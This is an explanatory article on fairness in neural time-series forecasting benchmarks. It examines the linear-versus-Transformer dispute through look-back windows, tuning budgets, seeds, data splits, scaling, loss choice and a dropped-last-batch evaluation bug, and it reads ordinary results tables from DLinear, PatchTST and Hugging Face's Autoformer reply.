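# Fair baseline comparisons in neural time-series forecasting: tuning budgets, random seeds and the linear-versus-Transformer dispute

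## What is compared in a long-horizon forecasting test

Time-series forecasting is the prediction of a quantity's future values from past values recorded at regular intervals, such as the hourly load on an electrical transformer or a daily exchange rate. Long-horizon forecasting predicts many future values at once, often several hundred. Since about 2020, machine-learning researchers have used a shared set of public datasets to compare each new long-horizon model with older ones. Most of the prominent new models were Transformers, neural networks that relate the parts of their input to one another through attention, using weights computed from the input itself. In *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022) reported that one-layer linear models had lower errors than the leading Transformers on nine such datasets. Much of the argument since then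 has been about whether the two kinds of model received comparable treatment, which is hard to judge without knowing how each number in a results table is produced.

### The task

In a forecasting test, a model receives the last L values of a series, its look-back window, and predicts the next T values, the forecast horizon. Most papers report results for T of 96, 192, 336 and 720, with shorter horizons of 24 to 60 steps for one small weekly dataset. The same T can cover very different spans of time, because 720 steps are 30 days of hourly readings but only five days of readings taken every ten minutes. T is part of the task and is the same for every model in a comparison, but the modeller usually chooses L, so two models in the same row of a table may well have received different amounts of history.

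A model can forecast T future values from one window in two ways. An iterated forecaster learns to predict one step ahead. It appends each prediction to the window and predicts the next step, repeating until it has T values. A direct forecaster produces all T values in one pass from the observed window, and its training minimises the error over all of them together.

Iterated forecasts accumulate error because, after the first step, the model's inputs include its own earlier errors. For example, if a series moves 1% of the way back to its mean at every step, the right one-step rule multiplies the current deviation by 0.99. If the fitted rule multiplies it by 0.97 instead, the two forecasts differ by only 2% of the starting deviation one step ahead. Ninety-six steps ahead, the right forecast is 0.99^96, or 38%, of the starting deviation, while the iterated forecast is 0.97^96, or about 5%.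 A direct forecaster has separate weights for step 96, so it can fit the 38% without forecasting the steps in between, but it has more weights to estimate. Zeng and colleagues note that iterated forecasts have smaller variance, and they prefer iteration when the one-step model is very accurate and the horizon T is fairly small.

*Informer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compared direct and step-by-step forecasting within one Transformer by changing only the decoder, the part that produces the forecast. On hourly electrical transformer temperatures with T = 480, the direct version had a mean squared error of 0.198 and the step-by-step version 0.392. At T = 336, the step-by-step version was slightly better, with 0.201 against 0.207. This single experiment on one dataset supports the idea that iteration can fail badly at long horizons, but it does not show the horizon at which the failure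 begins.

The choice between direct and iterated forecasting also affects how to interpret older results. Zeng and colleagues point out that in the earlier Transformer papers, the non-Transformer baselines (the existing or simple models used for comparison) all produced iterated forecasts. They suspected that much of the Transformers' early lead came from direct forecasting rather than attention. They checked this with linear models that forecast directly and have almost no other components.

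### Linear forecasters

Write x for the column of L values in the look-back window and x̂ for the column of T forecasts. The plainest model of Zeng and colleagues, which they call Linear, is

x̂ = W x

where W is a grid of weights with T rows and L columns. Each row holds the L weights that produce one future value. A row for the value one day ahead in an hourly series could, for instance, put a weight of 1 on the latest reading and 0 on everything else, which would amount to repeating the same hour of the day before. Trained weights do show patterns of this sort. For hourly road traffic, Zeng and colleagues found high weights on the latest reading in forecasts a whole number of days ahead, and higher ones still at whole weeks. They use the same W for every series in a dataset (this makes it a global model; a local model would have separate weights for each series), and they forecast each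 series from its own past alone.

DLinear adds a decomposition, which it borrows from a Transformer called *Autoformer* (2021). A moving average over 25 neighbouring values gives a smooth trend m, and subtracting it from the window leaves a remainder r. Each part then gets its own grid of weights:

m = moving average of x,  r = x − m,  x̂ = W₁ m + W₂ r

NLinear deals with series whose level has drifted since the training period. It subtracts the last observed value, x_L, from everything in the window, applies the weights, and adds the value back:

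x̂ = W (x − x_L) + x_L

If every value in the window rises by 5, NLinear's forecasts rise by exactly 5. The plain linear model's forecasts do the same only if each row of its weight matrix sums to one.

All three models are linear, meaning that each forecast is a weighted sum of the values in the window. This is true of DLinear too, because a moving average is also a weighted sum. DLinear can therefore produce exactly the same forecasts as the plain model, and the decomposition only changes which of them training is likely to reach.

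With L = 336 and T = 96, Linear and NLinear each have 96 × 336 = 32,256 weights, and DLinear has twice as many, 64,512. Transformers are far larger. On an electricity-consumption dataset, with L = 96 and T = 720, Zeng and colleagues counted 139,700 parameters in DLinear, 13.6 million in a standard Transformer and 20.7 million in FEDformer, the strongest Transformer they tested.

### How a Transformer makes a forecast

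A Transformer also combines past values using weights, but it computes new weights for each window. Chen and Wang (2026), in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, give the example of a model of inflation and interest rates. All its parameters are fixed after training, but it can weight the past months quite differently in a window of high inflation than in a calm one, whereas a linear forecaster applies the same W to both.

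The model begins by cutting the window into tokens, the units that attention relates to one another. Three choices are common:

- **Time steps.** In Informer and most other early models, a token holds the values of all the series at one moment. A window of 336 steps gives 336 tokens.
- **Patches.** PatchTST, the model that Nie, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *A Time Series is Worth 64 Words*, introduced, handles each series separately and groups 16 consecutive values into a token, starting a new one every 8 steps. With a little padding at the end, 336 steps become 42 tokens.
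- **Whole series.** Liu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *iTransformer*, make each series' entire window a single token, so that attention relates series to one another and other layers handle the passage of time.

Using patches rather than single time steps as tokens greatly reduces computation, because attention scores each token against all tokens. It computes 112,896 scores for 336 time steps but only 1,764 for 42 patches.

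Next, the model multiplies each token by learned weights to obtain a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token. If the tokens are time steps or patches, the model usually adds a second vector that marks each token's position, because attention alone does not account for order. Shuffling the inputs merely shuffles the outputs, as Su, Zuo and colleagues (2023) illustrate with a four-word sentence in *A Systematic Review for Transformer-based Long-term Series Forecasting*. Whole-series tokens do not need the marker because the order of the time steps is already fixed inside each token.

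Attention itself works on three further vectors that the model computes for each token: a query q, a key k and a value v. To update token i, it takes the inner product of that token's query with the key of every token j, divides by the square root of the key's length d, and converts the results into positive weights that sum to one:

a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

The updated vector for token i is the weighted average of all the value vectors, using these weights. A Transformer runs several of these operations in parallel, passes each token's vector through a small ordinary neural network, and repeats the block a few times.

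The last step turns the final vectors into T numbers. Informer gives its decoder a stretch of known values followed by T placeholders, and the decoder fills in all the placeholders in one pass. PatchTST joins the vectors end to end and applies one linear layer. Zeng and colleagues' plain model consists entirely of much the same operation, so the two models differ in what PatchTST does to the window before that layer.

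### Datasets, splits and errors

The same few datasets recur throughout this literature. The figures below follow Zeng and colleagues.

| Dataset | What it records | Series | Interval | Time steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1, ETTh2 | Load and oil temperature of electricity transformers in China, 2016–2018 | 7 | 1 hour | 17,420 |
| ETTm1, ETTm2 | The same, at finer intervals | 7 | 15 minutes | 69,680 |
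| Electricity | Consumption of 321 clients, 2012–2014 | 321 | 1 hour | 26,304 |
| Traffic | Road occupancy on San Francisco freeways, 2015–2016 | 862 | 1 hour | 17,544 |
| Weather | Temperature, humidity and other readings in Germany, 2020 | 21 | 10 minutes | 52,696 |
| Exchange-Rate | Exchange rates of eight countries, 1990–2016 | 8 | 1 day | 7,588 |
| ILI | Patients with influenza-like illness in the United States, 2002–2021 | 7 | 1 week | 966 |

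Different datasets sometimes share a name. The "Weather" dataset in the Informer paper is an older one, with hourly readings from nearly 1,600 places in the United States, and *Fourier-Mixed Window Attention* (2023) also uses it.

Researchers divide each dataset chronologically into three parts. They train the model on the first part, the training split, and use the second, the validation split, to choose between versions of the model. They should use the last part, the test split, only to score the final choice. The usual split for the ETT data, used by Zhou and colleagues, who collected it, is 12 months for training, 4 for validation and 4 for testing. For most other datasets, the usual proportions are 7:1:2. *A Review of the Long Horizon Forecasting Problem in Time Series Analysis* (2025) instead trains on the first 16 months of ETTm2, validates on the next 4 and tests on the last 4. Its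 test split covers months 21 to 24 of the two-year record, while the usual one covers months 17 to 20, so the two don't overlap.

Before training, researchers usually standardise each series: they subtract its mean and divide by its standard deviation, both computed on the training split. They then measure the errors on this scale. For n predicted values, with y the true value and ŷ the forecast,

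MSE = (1/n) Σ (y − ŷ)²  and  MAE = (1/n) Σ |y − ŷ|

Long-horizon forecasting tests compare models by mean squared error and mean absolute error, and lower is better for both. Each is averaged over all T forecast steps, all the series and every window in the test split, with each window starting one step after the last. The ETTh1 test split covers four 30-day months, or 2,880 hours. With T = 96, it contains 2,785 overlapping forecast windows, which give nearly 1.9 million errors across the seven series. Because these errors all come from the same four months, they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent errors would.

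Because the data are standardised, a forecaster that always predicted the training mean would have an MSE of about 1 if the test period resembled the training period. DLinear's MSE of 0.140 on Electricity at T = 96 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.37 standard deviations. An MSE of 1 is no longer a reliable reference point when the level or spread of the data has shifted. On ILI, where the shift is marked, the best linear result at T = 24 is 1.683.

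MSE and MAE can also rank models differently. MSE squares each error, so one error of 2 counts as much as four errors of 1, whereas under MAE it counts as much as two. In Zeng and colleagues' results on Weather at T = 96, DLinear has a lower MSE than NLinear (0.176 against 0.182) but a higher MAE (0.237 against 0.232).

### Trained configurations and architectures

Training sets a model's weights, but researchers choose other settings, called hyperparameters, before it starts. These include the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights), the size of the network, how long to train, the length of a patch, and usually L. One complete choice of hyperparameters is a configuration. Researchers normally train several configurations, keep the one with the lowest error on the validation split, and run only that one on the test split. Choosing by test error instead makes the reported error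 too low, because some configurations do well on a particular test period by luck.

Chance also affects the result through the random seed, a number that determines a neural network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. Training the same configuration with two different seeds produces two different models and, usually, two different errors. Some papers average over several runs (*Fourier-Mixed Window Attention* uses five). Linear forecasters trained step by step in the same way also depend on the seed, but their weights can instead be computed exactly by ordinary least squares, which needs no seed.

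An entry in a results table is therefore the error of one trained configuration, or an average over a few seeds of it, on one test period at one horizon. The claim that readers take away is usually about an architecture: that attention suits time series, or that it does not. Nie and colleagues' results on Traffic at T = 96 show how far the two can come apart. Their Transformer, with time steps as tokens, had an MSE of 0.518 with a look-back window of 96 steps and 0.397 with one of 336. DLinear, also with 336 steps, had 0.410. Set against the short-window Transformer, the linear model wins by about a fifth; against the long-window one it loses by 3%, and the attention mechanism is the same in both. (Grouping the time steps into patches brought the Transformer down further, to 0.367.)

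Drawing a conclusion about attention from these forecast errors requires an argument that each model's configuration came reasonably close to the best its architecture can do on that data. The errors alone cannot show this, because a high error can result from either too little tuning or a poor model.

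## The 2022 linear-model result and the replies, checked setting by setting

When two models in a results table differ in error, the cause may be a difference in set-up rather than architecture. To check, a reader can compare who ran each model, what look-back window they gave it, how they tuned its other hyperparameters, and how many training runs the reported number averages. These details are often in a table note or an appendix, and occasionally only in the code. After these checks, the 2022 linear-model result and two prominent replies to it each still support a true claim, but a narrower one than the headline.

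### What the early Transformers had to beat

In 2021, Informer won a best-paper award at AAAI, a large AI conference. Autoformer followed later that year and FEDformer in 2022, each with lower reported errors than its predecessors. *Autoformer* reported a 38% relative improvement on six benchmarks.

Each model came with a new form of attention. Informer computes full attention for only some of the queries. Hugging Face's *Multivariate Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting with Informer* (2023) explains how it selects them. For each query, Informer takes a random sample of the keys and subtracts the query's average score from its highest score. It keeps the queries with the largest gaps, and the number it keeps is proportional to the logarithm of the sequence length. A query with a small gap would spread its weight almost evenly and return little more than an average, so dropping it should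 lose little. Autoformer compares whole stretches of the sequence by measuring how strongly the queries correlate with the keys at every time lag. It keeps the few strongest lags, shifts the values by each of them and averages the shifted copies. For hourly data with a daily cycle, a lag of 24 would score highly. FEDformer applies attention to the frequencies that make up the series.

The non-Transformer baselines in these papers included ARIMA, a classical statistical model, and DeepAR, a recurrent neural network. These baselines forecast iteratively, while the new models forecast directly, so the comparisons changed both the forecasting method and the architecture.

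The papers of the Informer period also lacked a simple reference point. Ughi, Lomurno and Matteucci (2023), in *Two Steps Forward and One Behind*, complained that researchers often compared the new models only with one another. They proposed a baseline called Persistence, which forecasts the next T values by repeating the last T observed. Persistence has nothing to tune and no seed, and they found that some well-regarded Transformers had higher errors than it did. Zeng and colleagues had already run an even simpler baseline, which repeats only the last value. On Exchange-Rate it beat every Transformer they tested, by around 45%. The Informer-period papers do support the claim that their direct Transformers forecast these datasets better than the iterated baselines they ran, but they give little reason to attribute the improvement to attention.

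### The 2022 comparison, column by column

Zeng and colleagues compared their three linear models with the Transformers on nine datasets at four horizons each, or 36 settings. They reported that the linear models won in all cases, and in most cases had errors 20 to 50% below FEDformer's. The set-ups behind the two sides of that comparison were quite different:

| | Linear, DLinear, NLinear | FEDformer, Autoformer, Informer |
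|---|---|---|
| Source of the errors | Run by Zeng and colleagues | Copied from the FEDformer paper |
| Look-back window | 336 steps (104 on ILI) | 96 steps (36 on ILI) |
| Other hyperparameters | Few to choose | Published defaults |
| Spread over seeds in the main table | None given | None given |

Copying published error figures saves computing and can favour the copied model, since FEDformer's designers had every reason to configure it well, but a rerun can still produce a lower error. Zeng and colleagues' main table uses a copied MSE of 0.506 for FEDformer on ETTh1 at T = 720. When they trained FEDformer themselves in a separate experiment, its mean MSE over five runs was 0.468. The best linear result for that setting is 0.440, which is 13% below the copied figure and 6% below the rerun.

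The margin also depends on having three linear models to choose from, because Zeng and colleagues calculated each margin from whichever model had the lowest test error. This gives the linear side three attempts at the test split, and someone choosing a model in advance could not count on picking the best one. On ETTh1 at T = 720, NLinear's MSE is 0.440, DLinear's is 0.472 and the plain model's is 0.624, 23% worse than FEDformer's copied result. The choice makes little difference on the larger datasets, where the three models nearly tie. On Traffic at T = 96, all three have an MSE of 0.410.

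The difference in windows is harder to dismiss. Nie and colleagues later explained it by saying that the Transformers easily overfit a long window, while DLinear tends to underfit. If so, using a different window length for each kind of model is reasonable, because comparing two models at their best can be more informative than comparing them at a common setting that happens to suit one of them. But this needs evidence that the Transformers performed about as well as they could with 96 steps.

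In the 2022 paper, Zeng and colleagues tested this at T = 720 by varying the window from 24 to 720 steps. The linear models' errors fell substantially as the window grew, while the Transformers' errors stayed level or rose. They concluded that the Transformers were fitting noise in the longer windows and that 96 steps suited most of them. But they kept the Transformers' default settings throughout and did not try a smaller network or stronger regularisation (constraints that discourage fitting noise), either of which might have reduced any overfitting to long windows.

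### ETTh1 and Exchange-Rate at equal windows

Zeng and colleagues' own tables include a comparison at equal input windows. In the experiment described below, where they removed components from Informer, they also trained the plain linear model with an input window of 96 steps. The table shows the MSE from that experiment on ETTh1 beside the other results available for the dataset.

| Model and set-up on ETTh1 | T = 96 | T = 192 | T = 336 | T = 720 |
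|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 96 steps | 0.400 | 0.438 | 0.479 | 0.515 |
| FEDformer, 96 steps, copied | 0.376 | 0.420 | 0.459 | 0.506 |
| FEDformer, mean of five runs by Zeng and colleagues | 0.376 | 0.419 | 0.447 | 0.468 |
| FEDformer, best of six windows, run by Nie and colleagues | 0.376 | 0.423 | 0.444 | 0.469 |
| Linear, 336 steps | 0.375 | 0.418 | 0.479 | 0.624 |
| DLinear, 336 steps | 0.375 | 0.405 | 0.439 | 0.472 |
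| NLinear, 336 steps | 0.374 | 0.408 | 0.429 | 0.440 |

When both models get 96 input steps, FEDformer beats the plain linear model at all four horizons, by 2 to 6%. With 336 steps, the linear models are ahead, but the lead is narrow until T = 720, where it widens only if NLinear is included. The "all cases" result on this dataset therefore depends on the longer window. In the 2022 preprint, Zeng and colleagues said that FEDformer was competitive on ETTh1 and suggested that its frequency processing helped. The version published at AAAI in 2023 omits this remark but keeps the "all cases" claim.

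On Exchange-Rate, by contrast, a shorter history does not explain FEDformer's loss. With 96 steps of history, the plain linear model scores 0.084, 0.155, 0.301 and 0.763 at the four horizons, against 0.148, 0.271, 0.460 and 1.195 for FEDformer, so its errors are 35 to 43% lower. It is less clear how much this result matters. Nie and colleagues left Exchange-Rate out of their tests, arguing that in an efficient market the best forecast of tomorrow's price is today's. Beating FEDformer on such data does not require finding patterns, since repeating the last value had already beaten it. I would still count the result against the Transformers, because a forecasting model should be able to learn to repeat the last value.

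The fairest test of the window explanation across datasets is a rerun by Nie and colleagues, who trained FEDformer, Autoformer and Informer with six windows from 24 to 720 steps (24 to 144 on ILI) and kept the best result for each dataset and horizon. On ETTm1, this brought FEDformer's errors 12 to 18% below the copied ones, for example from 0.543 to 0.446 at T = 720. Even so, DLinear with a 336-step window had the lower MSE in 29 of the 32 settings they tested. FEDformer won the other three, at T = 720 on ETTh1 and at T = 336 and 720 on ETTh2, but NLinear's published results beat it in those.

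The rerun is also flawed. On Weather at T = 96, FEDformer's best MSE across the six windows was 0.238, but another table in the same paper lists 0.217. Since the six windows included the default of 96 steps, a faithful rerun should have done about as well as the published figure. Something besides the window must have differed, perhaps the software or the seed.

Apart from tuning, the models also differ in how they treat multiple series. The linear models forecast each series from its own past, while the older Transformers mixed all the series together in every token. Nie and colleagues changed Informer to handle each series separately, and its errors on Weather at the four horizons fell from 0.300, 0.598, 0.578 and 1.059 to 0.174, 0.214, 0.266 and 0.327. DLinear's errors are 0.176, 0.220, 0.265 and 0.323, so on this dataset Informer, with its attention intact, roughly matches the linear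 model once both treat the series in the same way. On Traffic, however, Informer barely improved at T = 96 and got worse at T = 192.

The claim that survives is that, on most of these datasets, linear forecasters with a long window had lower errors than the published versions of Informer, Autoformer and FEDformer, even after a search over window lengths. Those Transformers had a hundred times as many parameters, and the result justified asking every later paper to include a linear baseline, but it did not show that attention caused their higher errors.

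### Shuffled inputs and a dismantled Informer

Zeng and colleagues argued that attention is a poor fit for time series because it is insensitive to order. To test whether the trained models used order, they shuffled the time steps in the look-back window and measured how much the error rose, averaged over five runs.

On Exchange-Rate, shuffling raised the linear model's MSE by 27% on average over the four horizons and left the Transformers' errors almost unchanged. On ETTh1, it raised MSE by 81% for the linear model, 73% for FEDformer and 57% for Autoformer, but hardly changed it for Informer.

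If shuffling the inputs leaves a model's error unchanged, its accuracy did not depend on their order. Insensitivity to order explains the Exchange-Rate result fairly well, since a model that ignores order cannot identify the most recent value. But the ETTh1 figures show that FEDformer relies on order nearly as much as the linear model does, so not all Transformer forecasters are insensitive to it. The test is also uninformative for a model that already forecasts badly, because shuffling can't make it much less accurate. Informer's published errors on ETTh1 run from 0.865 to 1.181, around what a constant forecast at the training mean might score.

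A second version of the test swapped the first and second halves of the window. This raised the linear model's error by 47% on Exchange-Rate but only 5% on ETTh1, probably because ETTh1 has a daily cycle. In a 96-hour window, the swap moves every reading by exactly two days, so each position still holds a reading from the same hour of the day. On Exchange-Rate, the swap moves the latest value to the middle of the window, where the model no longer applies the weight it learned for the latest value.

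The other experiment turned Informer into a linear model in stages, with a window of 96 steps. Zeng and colleagues first replaced each attention layer with a linear layer. They then removed everything except the embedding (the layer that turns the inputs at each time step into a vector) and one linear layer, and finally removed the embedding. The MSE on ETTh1 was:

| Stage | T = 96 | T = 192 | T = 336 | T = 720 |
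|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informer | 0.865 | 1.008 | 1.107 | 1.181 |
| Linear layers in place of attention | 0.613 | 0.759 | 0.921 | 0.902 |
| Embedding and one linear layer | 0.454 | 0.686 | 0.821 | 1.051 |
| Linear model alone | 0.400 | 0.438 | 0.479 | 0.515 |

Replacing attention helped at every horizon. At the three longer horizons, however, the largest improvement came from the last step, which removed the embedding after attention had already been replaced. At T = 720 that step halved the error. Removing the embedding also stops the model from mixing the series, so the improvement fits with a result from Nie and colleagues, who kept Informer's attention but separated the series. Their version scored 0.590, 0.677, 0.710 and 0.777 on ETTh1, lower at every horizon than the version without attention that still mixed the series. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two groups' runs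 may differ in other ways.

The experiment shows that most of Informer's components made its forecasts worse on this dataset, but it cannot show this for Transformers in general because Informer is one of the weakest. FEDformer, which also has attention and an embedding, has lower error than the final linear model at all four horizons with the same input window.

Ughi and colleagues reached a similar result by simplifying a Transformer in steps. They cut it down to a single block in the encoder and decoder, then dropped the decoder, then removed attention, and reported that simplifying almost always lowered the error. An ordinary network of three fully connected layers also competed with the best published models. For most datasets they took the competing models' scores from the original papers, so their comparison also has the problem of copied scores.

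To test whether the Transformers did worse because the datasets were too small, Zeng and colleagues trained FEDformer and Autoformer on one year of Traffic data instead of the full training split of about 1.4 years. Errors were mostly slightly lower with the smaller amount. This makes a shortage of data a less likely explanation, but the experiment only removed data, so it could not show how the models would perform with ten or a hundred times as much.

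### Hugging Face's reply

In 2023, Hugging Face published a rebuttal, whose Chinese version is titled *Transformer 模型能够有效地进行时间序列预测 (使用 Autoformer)* ("Transformer models can forecast time series effectively (using Autoformer)"). It argued that Transformers do better than DLinear when the models have the same size and settings.

They measured error by MASE, the mean absolute scaled error. It divides the forecast's mean absolute error by the error that a simple seasonal rule makes on the training data. For hourly data with a daily cycle, the rule repeats the value from 24 hours earlier:

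MASE = mean |y − ŷ| over the forecast / mean |x_t − x_(t−24)| over the training data

Lower is better, and a value below 1 means the forecast's average error is smaller than the rule's average error on the training data. Autoformer scored 0.910 on Traffic and DLinear 0.965. The gap was wider on Electricity (0.751 against 0.831) and much wider on Exchange-Rate (1.087 against 1.690).

The Traffic test, for which the post gives the code, was a different task from the one in the 2022 paper. It used a 48-hour window to forecast the next 24 hours, whereas Zeng and colleagues gave their linear models a 336-hour window and forecast at least 96 hours ahead on this dataset. Two days of history are a severe handicap for a linear forecaster on road traffic. Thursday and Friday look much like Tuesday and Wednesday, but the first pair is followed by a Saturday and the second by another working day. A 336-hour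 window covers two full weeks, so it includes the previous two Saturdays.

Autoformer's inputs included the hour of the day, the day of the week, the day of the month and the day of the year for both the past and the forecast period, so it did not have to infer the day from the window. DLinear received none of these covariates. The authors gave this as the reason for DLinear's poor weekend forecasts, and acknowledged that a linear model with a large enough window could also learn the weekend pattern.

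The windows may not have been equal either. Hugging Face's Transformers also receive lagged values, which are readings from chosen earlier times added to each time step, so their input history spans the 48-hour window plus the longest lag. The default lags run from 1 to 7 steps, according to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*. The suggested lags for hourly data in GluonTS, the forecasting library used in the post, reach back 721 hours, or about 30 days. The post does not list the lags used for its Traffic result, so Autoformer's history could have covered from a little over two days to more than a month.

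The models also differed in size. DLinear had 4,700 parameters. The Autoformer in the test, Hugging Face's *autoformer-traffic-hourly*, has a 116 kB weights file. At the usual four bytes per parameter, that allows for up to 29,000 parameters, about six times as many. Both models are tiny by the standards of the 2022 comparison, and the gap between them is far smaller than the hundredfold gap there, so it probably matters less than the difference in inputs.

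The comparison used the same batch size and number of training epochs for all models, with one reported score for each. A shared training schedule is fair only if it suits both models, and no trials of other schedules were reported. The test data for Traffic were seven consecutive one-day windows for each of the 862 series, so every model was judged on a single week.

In the post's fuller table for Traffic, a standard Transformer without Autoformer's special attention had the lowest MASE, 0.876, when it forecast each series separately. When the standard Transformer and Informer forecast all the series jointly, their scores rose to 1.046 and 1.131, both worse than DLinear's. Forecasting the series separately made more difference than the choice between a Transformer and a linear model, much as in Nie and colleagues' experiment with Informer on Weather.

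The reply's one remaining result concerns short-term forecasting with calendar information. Small Transformers that handled each series separately and received the day of the week as an input forecast the next day's traffic 4 to 9% better than a DLinear model that received two days of history and no calendar information. This is useful for that task, but it does not contradict the 2022 result.

### PatchTST's comparison

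Nie and colleagues made the stronger reply, because they kept the original datasets and horizons and gave their Transformer an input window as long as DLinear's. They tested PatchTST with windows of 336 and 512 steps. They presented the 336-step version as the fair comparison with DLinear, whose errors they copied from Zeng and colleagues, and the 512-step version as an attempt at better results on the larger datasets. With 336 steps each, PatchTST had a lower MSE than DLinear in 30 of 32 settings, tied in one and lost in one.

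Nie and colleagues ran the search over six windows described above for the older Transformers, but did no search for DLinear. Keeping the best of six test results makes the older Transformers look better than they are, so this error works against the claim that a new model beats them. The search varied only the window, but for PatchTST they also used a smaller network on ILI, ETTh1 and ETTh2 to limit overfitting.

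They copied the error figures for two other Transformers, Pyraformer and LogTrans, and some of them cannot be right. An MSE can never be smaller than the square of the MAE for the same forecasts. On ILI at T = 24, Pyraformer has an MAE of 2.012, so its MSE must be at least 4.05, but the table gives 1.420, which would put Pyraformer ahead of the 336-step PatchTST. LogTrans has a similar entry on ETTh2. Neither entry affects the main conclusion, but readers can catch such mistakes without running any experiments by comparing each MSE with the square of its MAE.

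A more important inequality is how the models handle shifts in level. PatchTST applies instance normalisation, which subtracts the window's mean, divides by the window's standard deviation, and reverses both steps on the forecast. DLinear does not. Nie and colleagues also trained PatchTST without normalisation and described its effect as slight, noting that PatchTST still beat the other Transformers on most datasets, but they left DLinear out of that table. Comparing DLinear's errors with those of the unnormalised 336-step PatchTST reverses the result, with DLinear winning 21 of the 32 settings, tying two and losing nine. DLinear wins at every horizon on Traffic, ILI, ETTh1 and ETTm1.

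Normalisation is a legitimate part of a forecasting model, and PatchTST deserves credit for using it, but a linear model can use it just as easily. NLinear does something similar by subtracting the last input value, which makes it a better baseline than DLinear on datasets whose level drifts. On ETTh2 at T = 720, PatchTST's MSE of 0.379 is 37% below DLinear's 0.605 but only 4% below NLinear's 0.394. On ETTh1, NLinear beats the 336-step PatchTST at all four horizons, though never by more than 2%. Later researchers have built stronger linear forecasters than DLinear and NLinear.

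Most of PatchTST's gain over earlier Transformers came from treating the series separately, which the linear models had done from the start. When Nie and colleagues removed the patches on Traffic at T = 96, the MSE rose by only 0.030, whereas mixing the series raised it from 0.367 to 0.595, slightly worse than FEDformer's 0.576. On ETTh1 at the same horizon, removing the patches lowered the error slightly, from 0.375 to 0.365. Patches improved accuracy less, but they reduced computation enough to make long windows practical.

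Those long windows matter more on some datasets than on others. With a 96-step window on ETTh1, PatchTST scores 0.393, 0.445, 0.484 and 0.480 across the four horizons. The plain linear model with the same window is slightly better at the middle two horizons, and FEDformer's copied results are better at the first three. On Traffic, PatchTST easily beats FEDformer even with a 96-step window (0.477 against 0.587 at T = 96).

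The main PatchTST results come from a single seed. Nie and colleagues repeated the runs with five seeds and found small standard deviations, mostly below 0.003, but some of PatchTST's leads over DLinear are also small. On ETTm1 at T = 720, PatchTST leads by 0.005, which is less than its standard deviation over seeds of 0.0056. On Traffic at T = 96, it leads by 0.043 with a standard deviation of 0.0006, so seed variation cannot plausibly explain the difference.

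PatchTST's advantage is therefore best supported on Traffic, where it beats DLinear by about 7 to 10% with the same window and NLinear by nearly as much. This one case is enough to refute the view that attention is useless for long-horizon forecasting, but it does not establish a general advantage over linear models, and there is no sign of an advantage on ETTh1.

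## Giving every model the same data, inputs and test windows

Two models' errors are not comparable if the models trained on different months or were scored on different test windows, however well each was tuned. Splits, scaling and test windows define the task, so they have to be identical before tuning starts. Calendar inputs, window normalisation and parameters for individual series are harder to classify, because a designer can reasonably count them as parts of the model. They can differ in a comparison of complete systems, but they have to match if the comparison is meant to show what attention contributes.

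### Splits, scaling and loss

The hourly ETT files contain 17,420 readings, but the usual split of 12, 4 and 4 months (6:2:2) uses only the first 14,400. A researcher who applied the same ratio to the whole file would test on hours 13,937 to 17,420 instead of hours 11,521 to 14,400, and the two test periods would share only 464 hours.

Even well-run benchmarks can use different splits of the same dataset. For Solar, which records the power output of 137 photovoltaic plants, *TFB* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) lists a 6:2:2 split, while *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (Moretti, Marisca and colleagues, 2026) uses 7:1:2. Both test on the last fifth of the data, but models in the second study have a sixth more training data. The errors are also on slightly different scales, because the data are standardised with the mean and standard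 deviation of the training split.

Standardising the data divides every error by the standard deviation s, so MSE is proportional to 1/s². If a researcher computed s on the whole series and it was 10% larger than on the training split, every MSE would fall by 17% with no change in the forecasts. Scaling on the whole series also gives the model some information about the level of the test period. The usual rule, which *Three-Stage Learning Unlocks Strong Performance in Simple Models* (2026) states, is to fit the scaler on the training split only and apply it unchanged to the validation and test splits.

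Researchers should also train every model with the same loss, or at least report the difference. Suppose a quantity is 0 in nine hours out of ten and 10 in the other, and nobody can predict which hour will be 10. The constant forecast with the lowest mean squared error (MSE) is the mean, 1, which has an MSE of 9 and a mean absolute error (MAE) of 1.8. The one with the lowest MAE is the median, 0, which has an MSE of 10 and an MAE of 1. A model trained on squared error will therefore tend to look better on MSE and worse on MAE than the same model trained on absolute error.

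### The dropped last batch

Test code usually passes windows to a model in batches because this is faster than handling them one at a time. The number of windows is rarely a multiple of the batch size, so the last batch is usually incomplete. For several years, widely copied forecasting code discarded this last batch.

If the test split has S time steps, it contains

N = S − T + 1

forecast windows, and with batch size B the code discards the remainder when N is divided by B. For ETTh1 at T = 720, N = 2,880 − 720 + 1 = 2,161. A batch size of 32 gives 67 full batches, which hold 2,144 windows, and the code drops the other 17. A batch size of 512 gives four full batches, or 2,048 windows, and the code drops 113.

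| Windows dropped on ETTh1 | T = 96 | T = 192 | T = 336 | T = 720 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows in the test split | 2,785 | 2,689 | 2,545 | 2,161 |
| Batch size 32 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 17 |
| Batch size 128 | 97 | 1 | 113 | 113 |
| Batch size 512 | 225 | 129 | 497 | 113 |

(These counts let the first test windows draw their history from the validation split. If the history had to lie inside the test split, a model with a 512-step look-back window would face 416 fewer test windows than one with 96 steps.)

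Dropping an incomplete batch does little harm in training because the code shuffles the windows and leaves out different ones in each pass. Test code does not shuffle, so it always drops the latest windows. With 113 of them dropped, no forecast covers the last 113 hours of the test period.

Qiu and colleagues measured the effect on ETTh2, which has the same number of windows as ETTh1. They left the fault in place and varied the batch size:

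| MSE on ETTh2 | PatchTST | DLinear | FEDformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size 1 (nothing dropped) | 0.4203 | 0.4874 | 0.4120 |
| Batch size 32 | 0.4138 | 0.4831 | 0.4084 |
| Batch size 64 | 0.3999 | 0.4726 | 0.4022 |
| Batch size 128 | 0.3750 | 0.4539 | 0.3921 |
| Batch size 512 | 0.3483 | 0.4251 | 0.3736 |

Between the first and last rows, PatchTST's error falls by 17%, DLinear's by 13% and FEDformer's by 9%. The ranking also depends on the batch size, even when all three models share it. FEDformer has the lowest error at batch sizes 1 and 32, and PatchTST has the lowest from 64 upwards. Qiu and colleagues object to dropping the incomplete last batch unless every method does the same, but their figures suggest that this condition is not enough to make the comparison fair.

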